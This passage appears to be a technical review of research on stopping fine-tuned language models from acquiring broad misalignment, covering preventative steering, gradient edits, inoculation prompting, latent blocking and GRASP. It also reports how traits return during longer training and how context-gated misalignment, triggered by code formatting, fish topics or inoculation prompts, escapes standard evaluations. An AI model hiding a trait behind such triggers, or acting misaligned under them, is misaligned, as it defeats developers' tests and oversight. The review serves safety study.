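The check can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, C for hallucination turns negative at about ε = 1.14, but steering at ε = 9 barely worked. Across models, the size of the reversal also didn't predict how strong the protection was.

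In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuning raised hallucination to 99.2, and steering at ε = 3 lowered it only to 98.5. Inoculation lowered it to 56.3, so the trait could be at least partly blocked. Grant and colleagues used a slightly different statistic here, the cosine between v and the average gradient. Its value was −0.14 before any steering, which means the hallucination data already favoured movement away from the hallucination vector, and they found the same at all five layers they tested. The model therefore seems to have learned the trait by a route that the vector misses, but the measurement describes only the start of training, and the gradient could have changed later.

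### Removing the gradient component

Grant and colleagues then edited the gradient itself. At the output of each of the 28 layers they split g_t into a component along v and the rest, and changed only the component along v. With v scaled to length one and s = ⟨g_t, v⟩, the edits were:

- **Remove:** g_t − sv, so that the gradient gives no instruction to move along v.
- **Force against the trait:** g_t − sv − |s|v, so that the component always points away from the trait.
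- **Force toward the trait:** g_t − sv + |s|v, so that it always points toward the trait.

If v = (1, 0) and g_t = (3, 4), the edited gradients are (0, 4), (−3, 4) and (3, 4). The edits affect only the backward pass, which computes the weight updates. Without steering, the model's activations during training stay as they are.

The table gives malice scores after one epoch of fine-tuning on malicious data. Steering used ε = 2 at layer 20, and inoculation drew one of three prompts for each example.

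| Protection | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced against trait | Forced toward trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

Without protection, removing the gradient's component along the malice vector v made essentially no difference to how malicious the model became, partly because the component was small. If a typical token's gradient had a cosine of 0.0122 with v, only about 0.015% of its squared length would lie along v, and removing that component would leave nearly all of the training signal.

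The component still has a large effect when it consistently points one way. Forcing it toward the trait while training on harmless data produced a malice score of 97.7, although coherence fell to 47.5. So movement along v is enough to make the model malicious, even if a gradient along v isn't needed.

The edit in the forced-against run blocks v and also keeps pushing the model the other way, so the score of 0.5 does not show that blocking v alone blocks the trait. In the toy model, the gradient on a grows as a falls further below D, and reversing the gradient's sign makes a fall even faster.

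When Grant and colleagues continued a similar run for three epochs, the average projection onto the malice vector fell from −22.8 to −859.8 and coherence fell to zero. Ordinary steering at ε = 2 moved the projection only to −30.2, where it settled. After one epoch the forced-against model was still fairly coherent, at 81.8 compared with 89.4, so incoherence alone doesn't explain its low score. But a strong push against malice could produce that score even if other pathways to malice remained.

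Most of steering's protection seems to come from changes to the gradient in directions other than v. When the gradient's component along v was removed, steered training ended at a malice score of 43.2 and unsteered training at 89.6. If steering worked only by reversing the gradient along v, these scores should have been the same. Instead, they differed by 46.4 points, about 70% of the original 66.4-point protection.

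An analysis of those changes supports this. One direction accounts for 65.2% of the squared change that steering makes to the gradient, but its cosine with the malice vector v is only 0.254. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most about 7.8% of the total squared change lies along v. Steering makes the model's current state more malicious, which changes what every later layer contributes to the loss, so it can also reduce the pressure on other routes. The toy model leaves out this effect because its second term doesn't depend on ε.

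The rise from 23.6 to 43.2 is much larger than the changes from the same edits along a random direction, which left steered models with scores between 20.8 and 31.0. But the size of the rise may not be stable. In the earlier version of the paper, which used ε = 1.5 and a different learning-rate schedule, removing the component raised the steered model's score only from 7.8 to 9.9.

### Whether the trait took another route

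Activations can still change along v when v is removed from the gradient, so the 89.6 doesn't by itself show that malice developed along other directions. If it did show this, it would be the strongest evidence of a residual pathway in this line of research.

Under plain gradient descent, the edit does prevent a matrix W that adds Wz to the residual stream from learning to write more along v. W's update at each token is proportional to the edited gradient times zᵀ, and the edited gradient is perpendicular to v. Because the edit applies at every layer, later layers' writing matrices can't learn to restore v in this way either.

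The optimiser can undo this edit to the gradient. Grant and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient size. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the edited gradient is (4, −3), so their dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. On its first step, AdamW scales both entries to about the same size, giving a step proportional to (1, −1). The dot product with v is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the matrix changes along v. This drift could go toward or away from the trait, and the published experiments don't measure it.

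Weights that don't write to the stream directly provide a second way back. An attention layer can learn to look at different tokens, for example, and its existing output weights may then write more of v. To first order, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the activation at token t by

Δh_t ≈ η J_t Σ_u J_uᵀ g_u

where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over all tokens u. Even if every g_u is perpendicular to v, the products J_tJ_uᵀ can rotate the result so that Δh_t isn't. Nadaf's experiment gives a reason to take this seriously, since keeping the writing matrices from updating along his persona subspace left misalignment unchanged.

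Grant and colleagues checked how well the gradient predicts the actual change in activations. After one step of plain gradient descent on all the weights, steering had turned that change away from the malice vector in 88% of sequences at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. This shows that the gradient is a useful guide under steering, but it doesn't show what happens over an epoch of AdamW updates to a small adapter with the component removed.

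Grant and colleagues do not report the projection onto the malice vector v for the model that scored 89.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the malicious data raised the average projection by 5.7 units. A similar rise in this model would mean that the trait was still represented along v, and the experiment would provide no evidence of other routes. If the projection instead stayed near the original model's, the malice must have come largely from somewhere else. Without this measurement, the score of 89.6 shows only that the gradient along v is unnecessary for learning malice.

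The reported projections come from models trained for three epochs without gradient edits. The steered model mentioned earlier scored 33.3 for malice, although its projection was 7.0 units below that of the original model, which isn't malicious at all. A model inoculated with three prompts had nearly the same malice score, 31.6, but its projection was 2.2 units above the original model's. The average projection at layer 20 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the trait a model has learned when comparing across training methods.

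Another weakness of this evidence, besides the averaging discussed earlier, is that the projections were measured while the models read malicious training answers, but the malice scores rate answers the models wrote to other questions. The steered model's score also falls to 4.8 when the evaluation uses a different system prompt. Measuring the projections on the answers that the judge rated malicious would be much more informative.

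The counterweight explanation fits the results fairly well. In the steered model, fine-tuning would have taught some malice through other routes while pushing the activations down along v, offsetting part of that malice. Removing the gradient component during steering would weaken the counterweight, and the score did rise.

The hybrid run described earlier could test this explanation. If it is right, restoring the original model's component along v should make the steered model more malicious, because that removes the counterweight but leaves the other routes.

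Measured without the vector, C on the malicious data rose from 0.0122 before steered training to 0.0308 after it. Later fine-tuning on similar data without steering may therefore begin with a more consistent push toward the trait than it would in the original model. A developer should probably keep the steering on whenever such data might reappear.

### What inoculation prompts do differently

Inoculation prompting looks like preventative steering done in words, and its prompts shift the activations in a similar direction, but it affects the gradient differently. With three prompts, C fell from 0.0122 to 0.0023, close to zero but not reversed. This drop can't explain why inoculation works, because completely removing the component along v gave no protection on its own. Inoculation also worked equally well with the component removed (1.1 and 1.2), as the earlier table shows.

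Grant and colleagues also tried to imitate the inoculation prompts with vectors. At each layer, they computed the average change the prompts made to the activations and added it during training. This protected the model, but the gradients had an average cosine similarity of only 0.428 with those under inoculation, lower than the 0.665 between inoculation and no protection. Adding the average change at every layer can compound its effect, so a more careful imitation might match inoculation more closely.

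Inoculation consistently makes the malicious training text easier to predict. The usual explanation of preventative steering depends on this effect, and that explanation may fit prompts better than vectors. A prompt instructing the model to be cruel can account for many features of a cruel answer at once, including some that v doesn't represent. Grant and colleagues found the lower loss consistent with this idea but did not show that lower loss causes the protection.

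Inoculation has its own limits. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the malice score was 1.7 with a single fixed prompt, 31.6 when the prompt was chosen from three, and 75.7 when it was chosen from ten. The single prompt also blocked nearly all the capitals. When the model was already highly malicious, inoculation lowered its score by at most 1.6 points, while steering at ε = 9 lowered it by 88.4.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, one inoculation prompt left a malice score of 2.5 while the model still learned to write 83% capitals. Steering at ε = 6 left a malice score of 49.1, with 97% capitals. Most of the malice that remains after steering in that model can therefore be separated from harmless learning, even though steering along the vector doesn't separate it.

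All these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the training answers are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so adding a malice vector would also change which answers it tries and which ones earn a reward. The dose curves from supervised training may therefore not apply to reinforcement learning. Grant and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as an example of defensive training succeeding in practice. That work studied production reinforcement learning, where models had learned to exploit flaws in their reward.

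## Blocking features during fine-tuning, and the return of the trait

Under preventative steering, the weights can still change along the trait direction, and they often shift away from the trait. Ablation and latent blocking instead try to prevent change along a direction during fine-tuning. The model must then fit its training data through other changes, so these methods work only if those changes don't also produce the trait.

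### Ablating concepts during training

Later papers describe Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning as finding directions with principal component analysis or an SAE, selecting those that represent an unwanted concept, and ablating them during training only. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers without protection, 2.4% with the SAE version of the method, and 0.5% with the version based on principal components. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that the method gives a better trade-off than stopping training early, but lists as a drawback that it requires interpretability work on every new model.

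Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that ablates one direction, the mean difference between misaligned and aligned answers, in a band of late layers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter. Misalignment was 4.75% without ablation, 1.6% with it, and 4.4% when they ablated a random direction instead. About a third of the unprotected rate remained, compared with roughly a tenth for the principal-component version on the related coding model. The models differ and each figure for the single direction comes from one run, but the gap is consistent with a trait that occupies several directions.

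Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction during training differs from ablating it, and can strengthen the trait. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% (averages of three runs). Subtracting random vectors of the same length left it between 15.5% and 19.4%. The toy model of preventative steering predicts the rise. With −ε in place of ε, training ends at a = D + ε, so the model overshoots once the developer stops subtracting. Ablation doesn't push the model to overshoot, because it deletes whatever the weights write along the direction, so writing more can't lower the loss. Nadaf points out that misalignment fell when Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out of a model trained on the same medical data.

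### Finding latents that induce and repair misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu start with the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned for one epoch on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They apply an SAE trained on the output of layer 20 to both. Their search resembles OpenAI's, but it also keeps latents that became less active, and it tests each candidate on both models.

1. They run both models on OpenAI's 44 misalignment prompts and keep the 250 latents whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.
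2. They steer with each of these latents at a fixed strength. In the induction test, they push the original model the way fine-tuning had moved the latent, and measure how much misalignment appears. In the repair test, they push the misaligned model the opposite way and measure how much disappears. The best 40 rising and 40 falling latents go through.
3. They repeat both tests at a range of strengths, use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the 20 best latents.

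A latent's score is the sum of the two effects. If it raised misalignment in the original model from 0 to 12% and lowered it in the misaligned model from 40% to 28%, it would score 24 points, which is also the average for the 20 latents they chose. (For their main set they actually ranked by repair alone, after requiring some effect on both tests, and found that this made no meaningful difference.)

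The repair test should detect latents like the science-fiction one that Vetter and colleagues found, which was much better at removing misalignment than at causing it. But as with any repair by steering, passing the test doesn't prove that a latent carried the trait.

### The one-sided penalty

Let z_k be the activation of latent k at one token in the model under training, and let b_k be its activation when a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. K⁺ is the set of chosen latents that rose during harmful fine-tuning, and K⁻ is the set of those that fell. The blocking penalty is

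L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ ReLU(z_k − b_k)² over K⁺ + Σ ReLU(b_k − z_k)² over K⁻ ]

and training minimises

L_total = L_task + λ L_block

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 2.0 in the original model. If fine-tuning raises it to 2.5, it adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the penalty at that token. If fine-tuning lowers it to 1.5, it adds nothing. For a latent in K⁻, only decreases are penalized. If the K⁺ latent rose by 0.5 at every token, it would add 250 to the loss at λ = 1,000. The ordinary loss is a few units at most, so training should keep the rise much smaller than 0.5.

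Because the fine-tuned model is compared with the original on the same text, it can keep using these latents wherever the original did. Ablation would remove that existing use along with any new use. The comparison requires an extra pass through the frozen original model at every training step.

### Results after one epoch

The evaluation uses 29 prompts held out from latent selection. Two judge models grade each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and answers scoring 4 or 5 count as misaligned. The resulting misalignment rates are therefore not comparable with rates that count answers with alignment scores below 30. The original model's misalignment rate was 0%.

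| Training data and setting | λ | Misaligned without penalty | Misaligned with penalty | Remaining share | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, all layers trained | 1,000 | 40% | 21% | 53% | Negligible |
| Finance, all layers trained | 100,000 | 40% | 2.8% | 7% | 12% |
| Finance, layers 21–32 frozen | Up to 50,000 | 38% | 3% | 8% | Near the level without penalty |
| Average of six domains | 13,000 | – | – | 7% | Up 2.7 points |

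At λ = 1,000, more than half of the misalignment remained. Raising λ to 100,000 on the same latents removed most of it, so the original penalty was largely just too weak. The stronger penalty may have made some misaligned answers incoherent instead, especially since the judges' "incoherent" category includes absurd and off-topic answers. But even if all the incoherent answers (12%) would otherwise have counted as misaligned, the total would be 14.8%, still far below 40%.

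The penalty at layer 20 directly affects only the weights up to that layer, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu suspected that later layers might adapt around it. Freezing those layers kept incoherence low at strong penalties, which suggests that changes in them had caused much of the incoherence.

The training task is itself harmful, so a successful run produces a model that gives bad financial advice but otherwise behaves well. At λ = 1,000, the protected model gave bad financial advice about as reliably as the unprotected one. This result is more informative than Nadaf's ablation during training, which also blocked the harmful advice. It also shows that a model can learn a narrow harmful task with much less of the broad trait.

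Blocking the same 20 latents, which were found with financial data alone, also protected models trained on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. Across six domains, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the training task fell by about 4% in relative terms. Blocking latents found with health data protected a model trained on financial data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a different SAE and new latents for each, and misalignment again fell substantially.

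The researchers compared latent blocking with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering after training, and a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities. Latent blocking removed more misalignment than any of these at the same level of performance on the training task. Because the researchers chose the settings for every method, including their own, an outside comparison would be more convincing. No independent replication is known.

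### Which latents matter, and how many

Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, so the protection isn't a general effect of adding a penalty. Penalising the 20 latents whose activation had changed most, selected without the steering tests, reduced misalignment only partly, so many of the changes that accompany misalignment evidently do little to cause it.

The direction of the penalty matters too. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly swapped latents between K⁺ and K⁻, protection became much weaker. Penalising both rising and falling latents worked better than penalising either group alone. OpenAI's ranking would have missed the falling latents.

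Misalignment fell as the number of penalised latents grew from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so those three were not especially important.

This pattern makes sense if the latents can substitute for one another. Suppose training could produce the trait through any of 13 latents and always used the easiest one available. Penalising ten of them would leave three available, penalising the other three would leave ten, and only penalising all 13 would stop the trait. The measured curve declines more gradually than this, and it comes from one model, but it suggests that the model can switch between latents within a single epoch.

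Larger sets, of up to 100 latents, generally reduced misalignment further. They also interfered more with the training task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training. The best compromise was a set of 42 latents. The paper gives slightly different results for this set in different places, with reductions in misalignment of 95% to 98% and a relative improvement of 25% to 40% on the (harmful) training tasks. Among sets of equal size, the choice of misaligned models from which the latents came made little difference.

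### The trait returns

One epoch is only about 92 weight updates (5,900 examples in batches of 64). When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The model they examined most closely was trained for two epochs on financial data at λ = 3,000, and about 32% of its answers were misaligned.

Dividing this 32% by the earlier 40% would not give a valid remaining share, because the longer runs had twice as much training. The one-epoch runs started at a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and lowered it steadily to zero, while the longer runs kept it at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. The average learning rate over the first epoch is therefore the same, but the longer runs continued for a second epoch. A fair comparison would use the unprotected rate after two epochs on the constant schedule, which the paper's text doesn't give.

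It's also unclear how much of the 32% misalignment returned and how much was never blocked. A penalty of λ = 3,000 lies between two strengths that left 21% and 2.8% after one epoch, so this model may still have been noticeably misaligned halfway through training. The gradual rise over the epochs is better evidence of a return than the 32% figure alone.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

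- **Drifting features.** The model's internal representations change so much that the 20 latents no longer stand for what they did at the start.
- **Incomplete coverage.** Other directions at layer 20 can also produce the trait.
- **A bypass in later layers.** Layers 21 to 32 learn to produce the trait from an activation that contains little sign of it.

The last two match the two kinds of residual pathway described at the start. Drift would be more like losing track of the target.

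### Evidence on drifting features

To check for drift, Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured how well the SAE reconstructed the model's layer-20 activations as training continued. The squared error and cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions both stayed stable. They call this a lightweight check, and it is weak evidence against drift because the measures average over everything the SAE represents. Twenty latents out of about 131,000 could change roles with almost no effect on either measure.

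An experiment designed to test for a bypass gives a better argument against drift. Misalignment still returned when the longer runs were repeated with layers 21 to 32 frozen. In these runs, training changed neither the layers that turn layer-20 activations into words nor the SAE that reads those activations. The same layer-20 activations therefore have the same latent values and the same effect on the output before and after training. A latent's meaning to the rest of the model can't have drifted, so training must have changed the activations themselves.

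This reasoning applies only to the frozen runs. In ordinary runs, the later layers could also have changed how they use the penalised latents, but the trait evidently returns even without that change.

### Evidence on later layers

The frozen runs rule out the strongest version of the bypass explanation, that the trait can return only if later layers adapt. They don't show what happened in the model with 32% misalignment, where all the layers could change.

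Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore used activation patching, replacing some of that model's activations with the original model's. For each new token, they gave both models the same text so far and substituted the original model's layer-20 activation at that token. The fine-tuned layers 21 to 32 then ran from there. Misalignment dropped to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

This is strong evidence that the later layers could not produce the trait by themselves. If they had learned a complete bypass, the model would have shown the trait even when those layers received ordinary activations. The later layers may still have contributed, for example by amplifying a signal already present at layer 20.

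The patch replaces the whole activation, so it can't show which part of layer 20 carried the trait. Restoring only the 20 penalised latents, as in the hybrid run described earlier, would have been more informative.

In a second, less convincing patching experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at only the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time, and then let the model answer normally. Replacing them before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. They treat this as weak evidence that the earlier layers set up the behaviour.

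Early replacements might reduce misalignment more than late ones wherever the trait arises, simply because they affect more layers. The model uses information from the prompt at every layer when it generates a token. A replacement at layer 5 changes that information at layers 6 to 32, while a replacement at layer 25 changes it only at layers 26 to 32.

### Evidence on other directions at layer 20

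Incomplete coverage is the leading explanation, since drift is unlikely and later layers don't fully explain the trait's return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the missing directions by repeating their whole search, this time comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. The 20 best latents from this search scored 14 points on average, compared with 24 for the first set.

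Layer 20 therefore contained other latents that could induce and repair misalignment. Their lower scores may understate their strength, since repair can't remove more misalignment than a model has, and this model was probably less misaligned than the one used in the first search. But even though these latents could steer the model, it may not have been using them.

They then repeated the longer training with 100 latents drawn from both searches. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every penalty strength and throughout training. This is good evidence that blocking 20 latents had left some pathways to misalignment open, but it doesn't show that the newly found latents were responsible for the improvement. The new set was five times as large, and in the earlier comparisons size had mattered much more than where the latents came from. A control with 100 latents from the first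 search alone would separate the two effects.

The incomplete-coverage explanation also assumes that the original 20 latents stayed suppressed. The blocking penalty remained near zero as misalignment returned, but it covers only the training answers. Even on those answers, an average near zero could miss occasional activity. A latent that rose by 1 at one token in every thousand would add only 0.001 to the penalty.

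The first step of the second search computes how much every latent's average activation differs between the original model and the later one on the 44 misalignment prompts, so it must have measured the change in the 20 penalised latents. If they hardly changed on those prompts, the trait must have used something else. If they rose, the penalty failed to carry over from financial answers to other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the second set of latents as new, which hints that the original 20 hardly changed, but they don't report the changes for those 20.

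Together, the experiments make it very likely that the returning trait passed through layer 20, and fairly likely that it did so outside the penalised latents. They provide less evidence about whether it passed through other SAE latents or through the SAE's error term, which no set of latents would cover.

### A second case of return

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return with a block on weight updates. Their method, GRASP, begins by fine-tuning a model with an adapter and no protection. For each weight matrix, they take the largest component of the adapter's change, which has the form uvᵀ. Here v is the input direction that activates the component and u is the output direction in which it writes. They then discard the adapter and train a new one, removing that component from the gradient G of every matrix at each step:

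G′ = G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The idea is that a persona shared by all the training examples should dominate the update, while a varied task should spread over many smaller components. No one has to label the unwanted trait. For comparison, the researchers also blocked a labelled direction, the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers.

The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. The last column shows each protected model's increase in insecure code as a share of the unprotected model's increase.

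| Block | Epochs | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | 4.0% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% | 99% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% | 86% |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% | 97% |

With the labelled direction blocked, most of the misalignment appeared in the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding new directions in which to encode the persona, but they did not test that explanation. The low rate after one epoch could partly reflect incomplete training, since the model had learned only 72% of the task. The GRASP model, however, went on to learn 97% of it without any measured misalignment, so learning the task doesn't force the trait to return. (With 800 sampled answers, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to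 about 0.4%.)

They also checked how much of the removed component the AdamW optimiser brought back. In a smaller model trained on medical advice, the share of the weight change along uvᵀ was on average 49 times smaller with GRASP than without it. The optimiser therefore brought back little of the component in that model, but the check doesn't cover the labelled direction that failed.

GRASP was less effective on other data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained for one epoch on bad medical advice, it lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%. The researchers also trained this model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and measured how often it gave right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics. The probability rose from 0.336 to 0.473 without protection and to 0.397 with GRASP, so about 45% of the rise remained (0.061/0.137). Ablating the corresponding directions from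 the activations during training left about 90% (0.123/0.137). A single component per matrix evidently accounted for only part of the political drift.

### Wider blocks and shorter training

If traits return through directions that a block doesn't cover, a wider block is the obvious remedy. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest penalising latents at several layers and adjusting λ during training, but tested neither idea. When they moved the penalty to the last layer and chose latents there, it worked much less well than at layer 20. Their SAE for the last layer came from the base version of Llama rather than the chat version, which may have contributed to the weaker result.

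*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does penalise several layers at once, to protect safety behaviour while a model learns to reason. Its extra loss term is

γ · (1/|M|) Σ d_ℓ²

where M is a chosen set of layers, d_ℓ is how far training has moved the activations at layer ℓ along a safety direction, and γ is the strength. Because the distance is squared, movement either way costs the same. This makes it harder for a later layer in the set to restore a change that an earlier one suppressed. But each layer has only one direction, and the penalty doesn't directly affect movement perpendicular to it. It would therefore help against a bypass in later layers more than against incomplete coverage, which seems to have been the main problem for latent blocking.

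A simpler remedy is to stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* evaluated models repeatedly as they learned to write insecure code, and found that on average they had acquired 93% of the skill before misalignment appeared. In one of two runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole task by its last safe checkpoint, at step 8 of 40. Misalignment also rose late in the labelled-direction runs, as the model learned the last quarter of its task. Early stopping doesn't target particular directions, so it can't miss one, but it depends on evaluations that catch the trait when it first appears.

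## Traits that appear only in certain contexts

An evaluation can detect a trait only if the trait appears in the model's answers to the evaluation's questions. Some fine-tuned models behave well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt contains a particular cue, such as a request to format the answer as code. Persona vectors and standard tests can both miss a trait like this.

### What a gate does to a persona vector

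Suppose fine-tuning adds g(x)u to the activation on prompt x. Here u is a direction of length one that produces the trait, and the gate g(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. A developer who extracts a persona vector from this model gets

v = v₀ + (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)u

where v₀ is the vector that the same prompts would give without the gated trait, and ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ are the average gate values in the trait and anti-trait sets. If no extraction prompt contains the cue, both averages are zero and v = v₀. Adding the cue to every prompt doesn't help, because both averages are then 1 and the term cancels. The cue has to be more common in the trait set than in the anti-trait set.

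Developers who want to protect a model during fine-tuning usually extract the vector before training, when the gate doesn't exist yet, so they get v₀ in any case. That vector may still point along u if the ordinary and gated forms of the trait use the same direction.

A clean score on ordinary questions is no evidence about a gated trait, because none of those questions contain the cue that activates it. Testing a wider range of prompts helps, but it takes many prompts to find a rare cue. If one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, a random set of 48 prompts has a 95% chance of missing it, and a developer would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Sampling 100 answers to each question doesn't improve these odds, because all 100 answers share the same prompt.

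### Why training produces gates

A gate can arise in a toy model where the trait level on a prompt x is a + c·s(x). Here s(x) is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise, a is the unconditional part of what the model learns, and c is the conditional part. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same split in words, saying that a model can fit bad data by shifting its general tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to features of the training prompts.

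Suppose every training answer shows the trait at level 1 and every training prompt contains the cue. Any a and c that add up to 1 fit these data. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both equally, so it ends at a = c = ½, and the model shows the trait at half strength on prompts without the cue. If the training data also include good answers to such prompts, only a = 0 and c = 1 fits both kinds of data, whatever their proportions. The good answers remove the trait from prompts without the cue but leave it at full strength on prompts with the cue.

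Real models trained only on bad data show both parts. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the 20% misalignment Betley and colleagues found on their selected questions rose to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes close to testing the other prediction, that constraining ordinary behaviour confines the trait more closely to its trigger. Its experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger as the system prompt, and then measured misalignment on general questions under the trigger and five other system prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning, misalignment was only weakly confined to the trigger, averaging 19.9 on a measure of this confinement. Preserving the model's default persona during training raised the measure to between 56.6 and 65.4 across four triggers. Misalignment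 under the trigger hardly changed, at 61.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 62.7% with the persona preserved.

The goal of that experiment was to confine a trait to certain contexts. The same result should concern developers trying to remove a trait, because many safety measures work by preserving the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Mixing in benign data

Diluting bad data with good data is a common remedy for emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat, then asked the models the eight standard questions. With up to 90% insecure code, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and below 2.1% in GPT-4.1.

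They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with code. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the formatting request alone doesn't cause misalignment. Some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

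In GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of bad data barely changed the misalignment rate when the cue was present, which is roughly what the toy model predicts. Results on individual questions were less regular. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates didn't overlap.

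A subject can serve as a cue, just as a format can. In another dataset, every recipe for a fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% when they set a question about quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when they asked about a seafood dinner party.

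These three questions are a selection, and the rates are much lower than with the coding prompt. The misbehaviour was still broad, since none of the questions asked for a recipe. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test on which ordinary emergent misalignment lowers the score, so a developer who ran that test too would have seen nothing wrong.

### Benign training afterwards

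Developers can also train on good data after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After all 10,000 examples, the misalignment rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

This is weak evidence that the gate survived. If both rates cover all three training runs, they amount to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 with the prompt and one without it. The misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. Later benign training worked far better here than mixing did, and better than the toy model predicts. In that model, training on good answers to uncued prompts would reduce a to zero without changing c, so in the real network much of the correction must have carried over to the cued prompts.

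Safety training on chat-like prompts doesn't always carry over to other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on production reinforcement learning, in which this kind of training, applied later, removed misalignment from chat-like tests. On tests where the model acts as an agent, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained.

Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code presented as teaching material can also make its misalignment depend on context. GPT-4.1 trained on this data was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the note. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

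### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Inoculation prompting makes it easy for a model to learn to show a trait only when a certain kind of instruction is present, because every training prompt contains that kind of instruction and no ordinary prompt does. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of harmful advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The five resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average without a system prompt, compared with 48.1% when the inoculation prompt was restored.

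Other prompts can also trigger misaligned answers, so a developer can't prevent them just by never using the inoculation prompt again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same inoculation prompt and then told it to be a maximally truth-seeking AI. Instructions like this produced misaligned answers from the inoculated model, at rates of up to 31%, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

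A second test mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that ask for answers in an unusual format and whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. After training on this mix without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked to answer in that format. Inoculating it by training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this in nine of ten runs, as long as the test had no system prompt.

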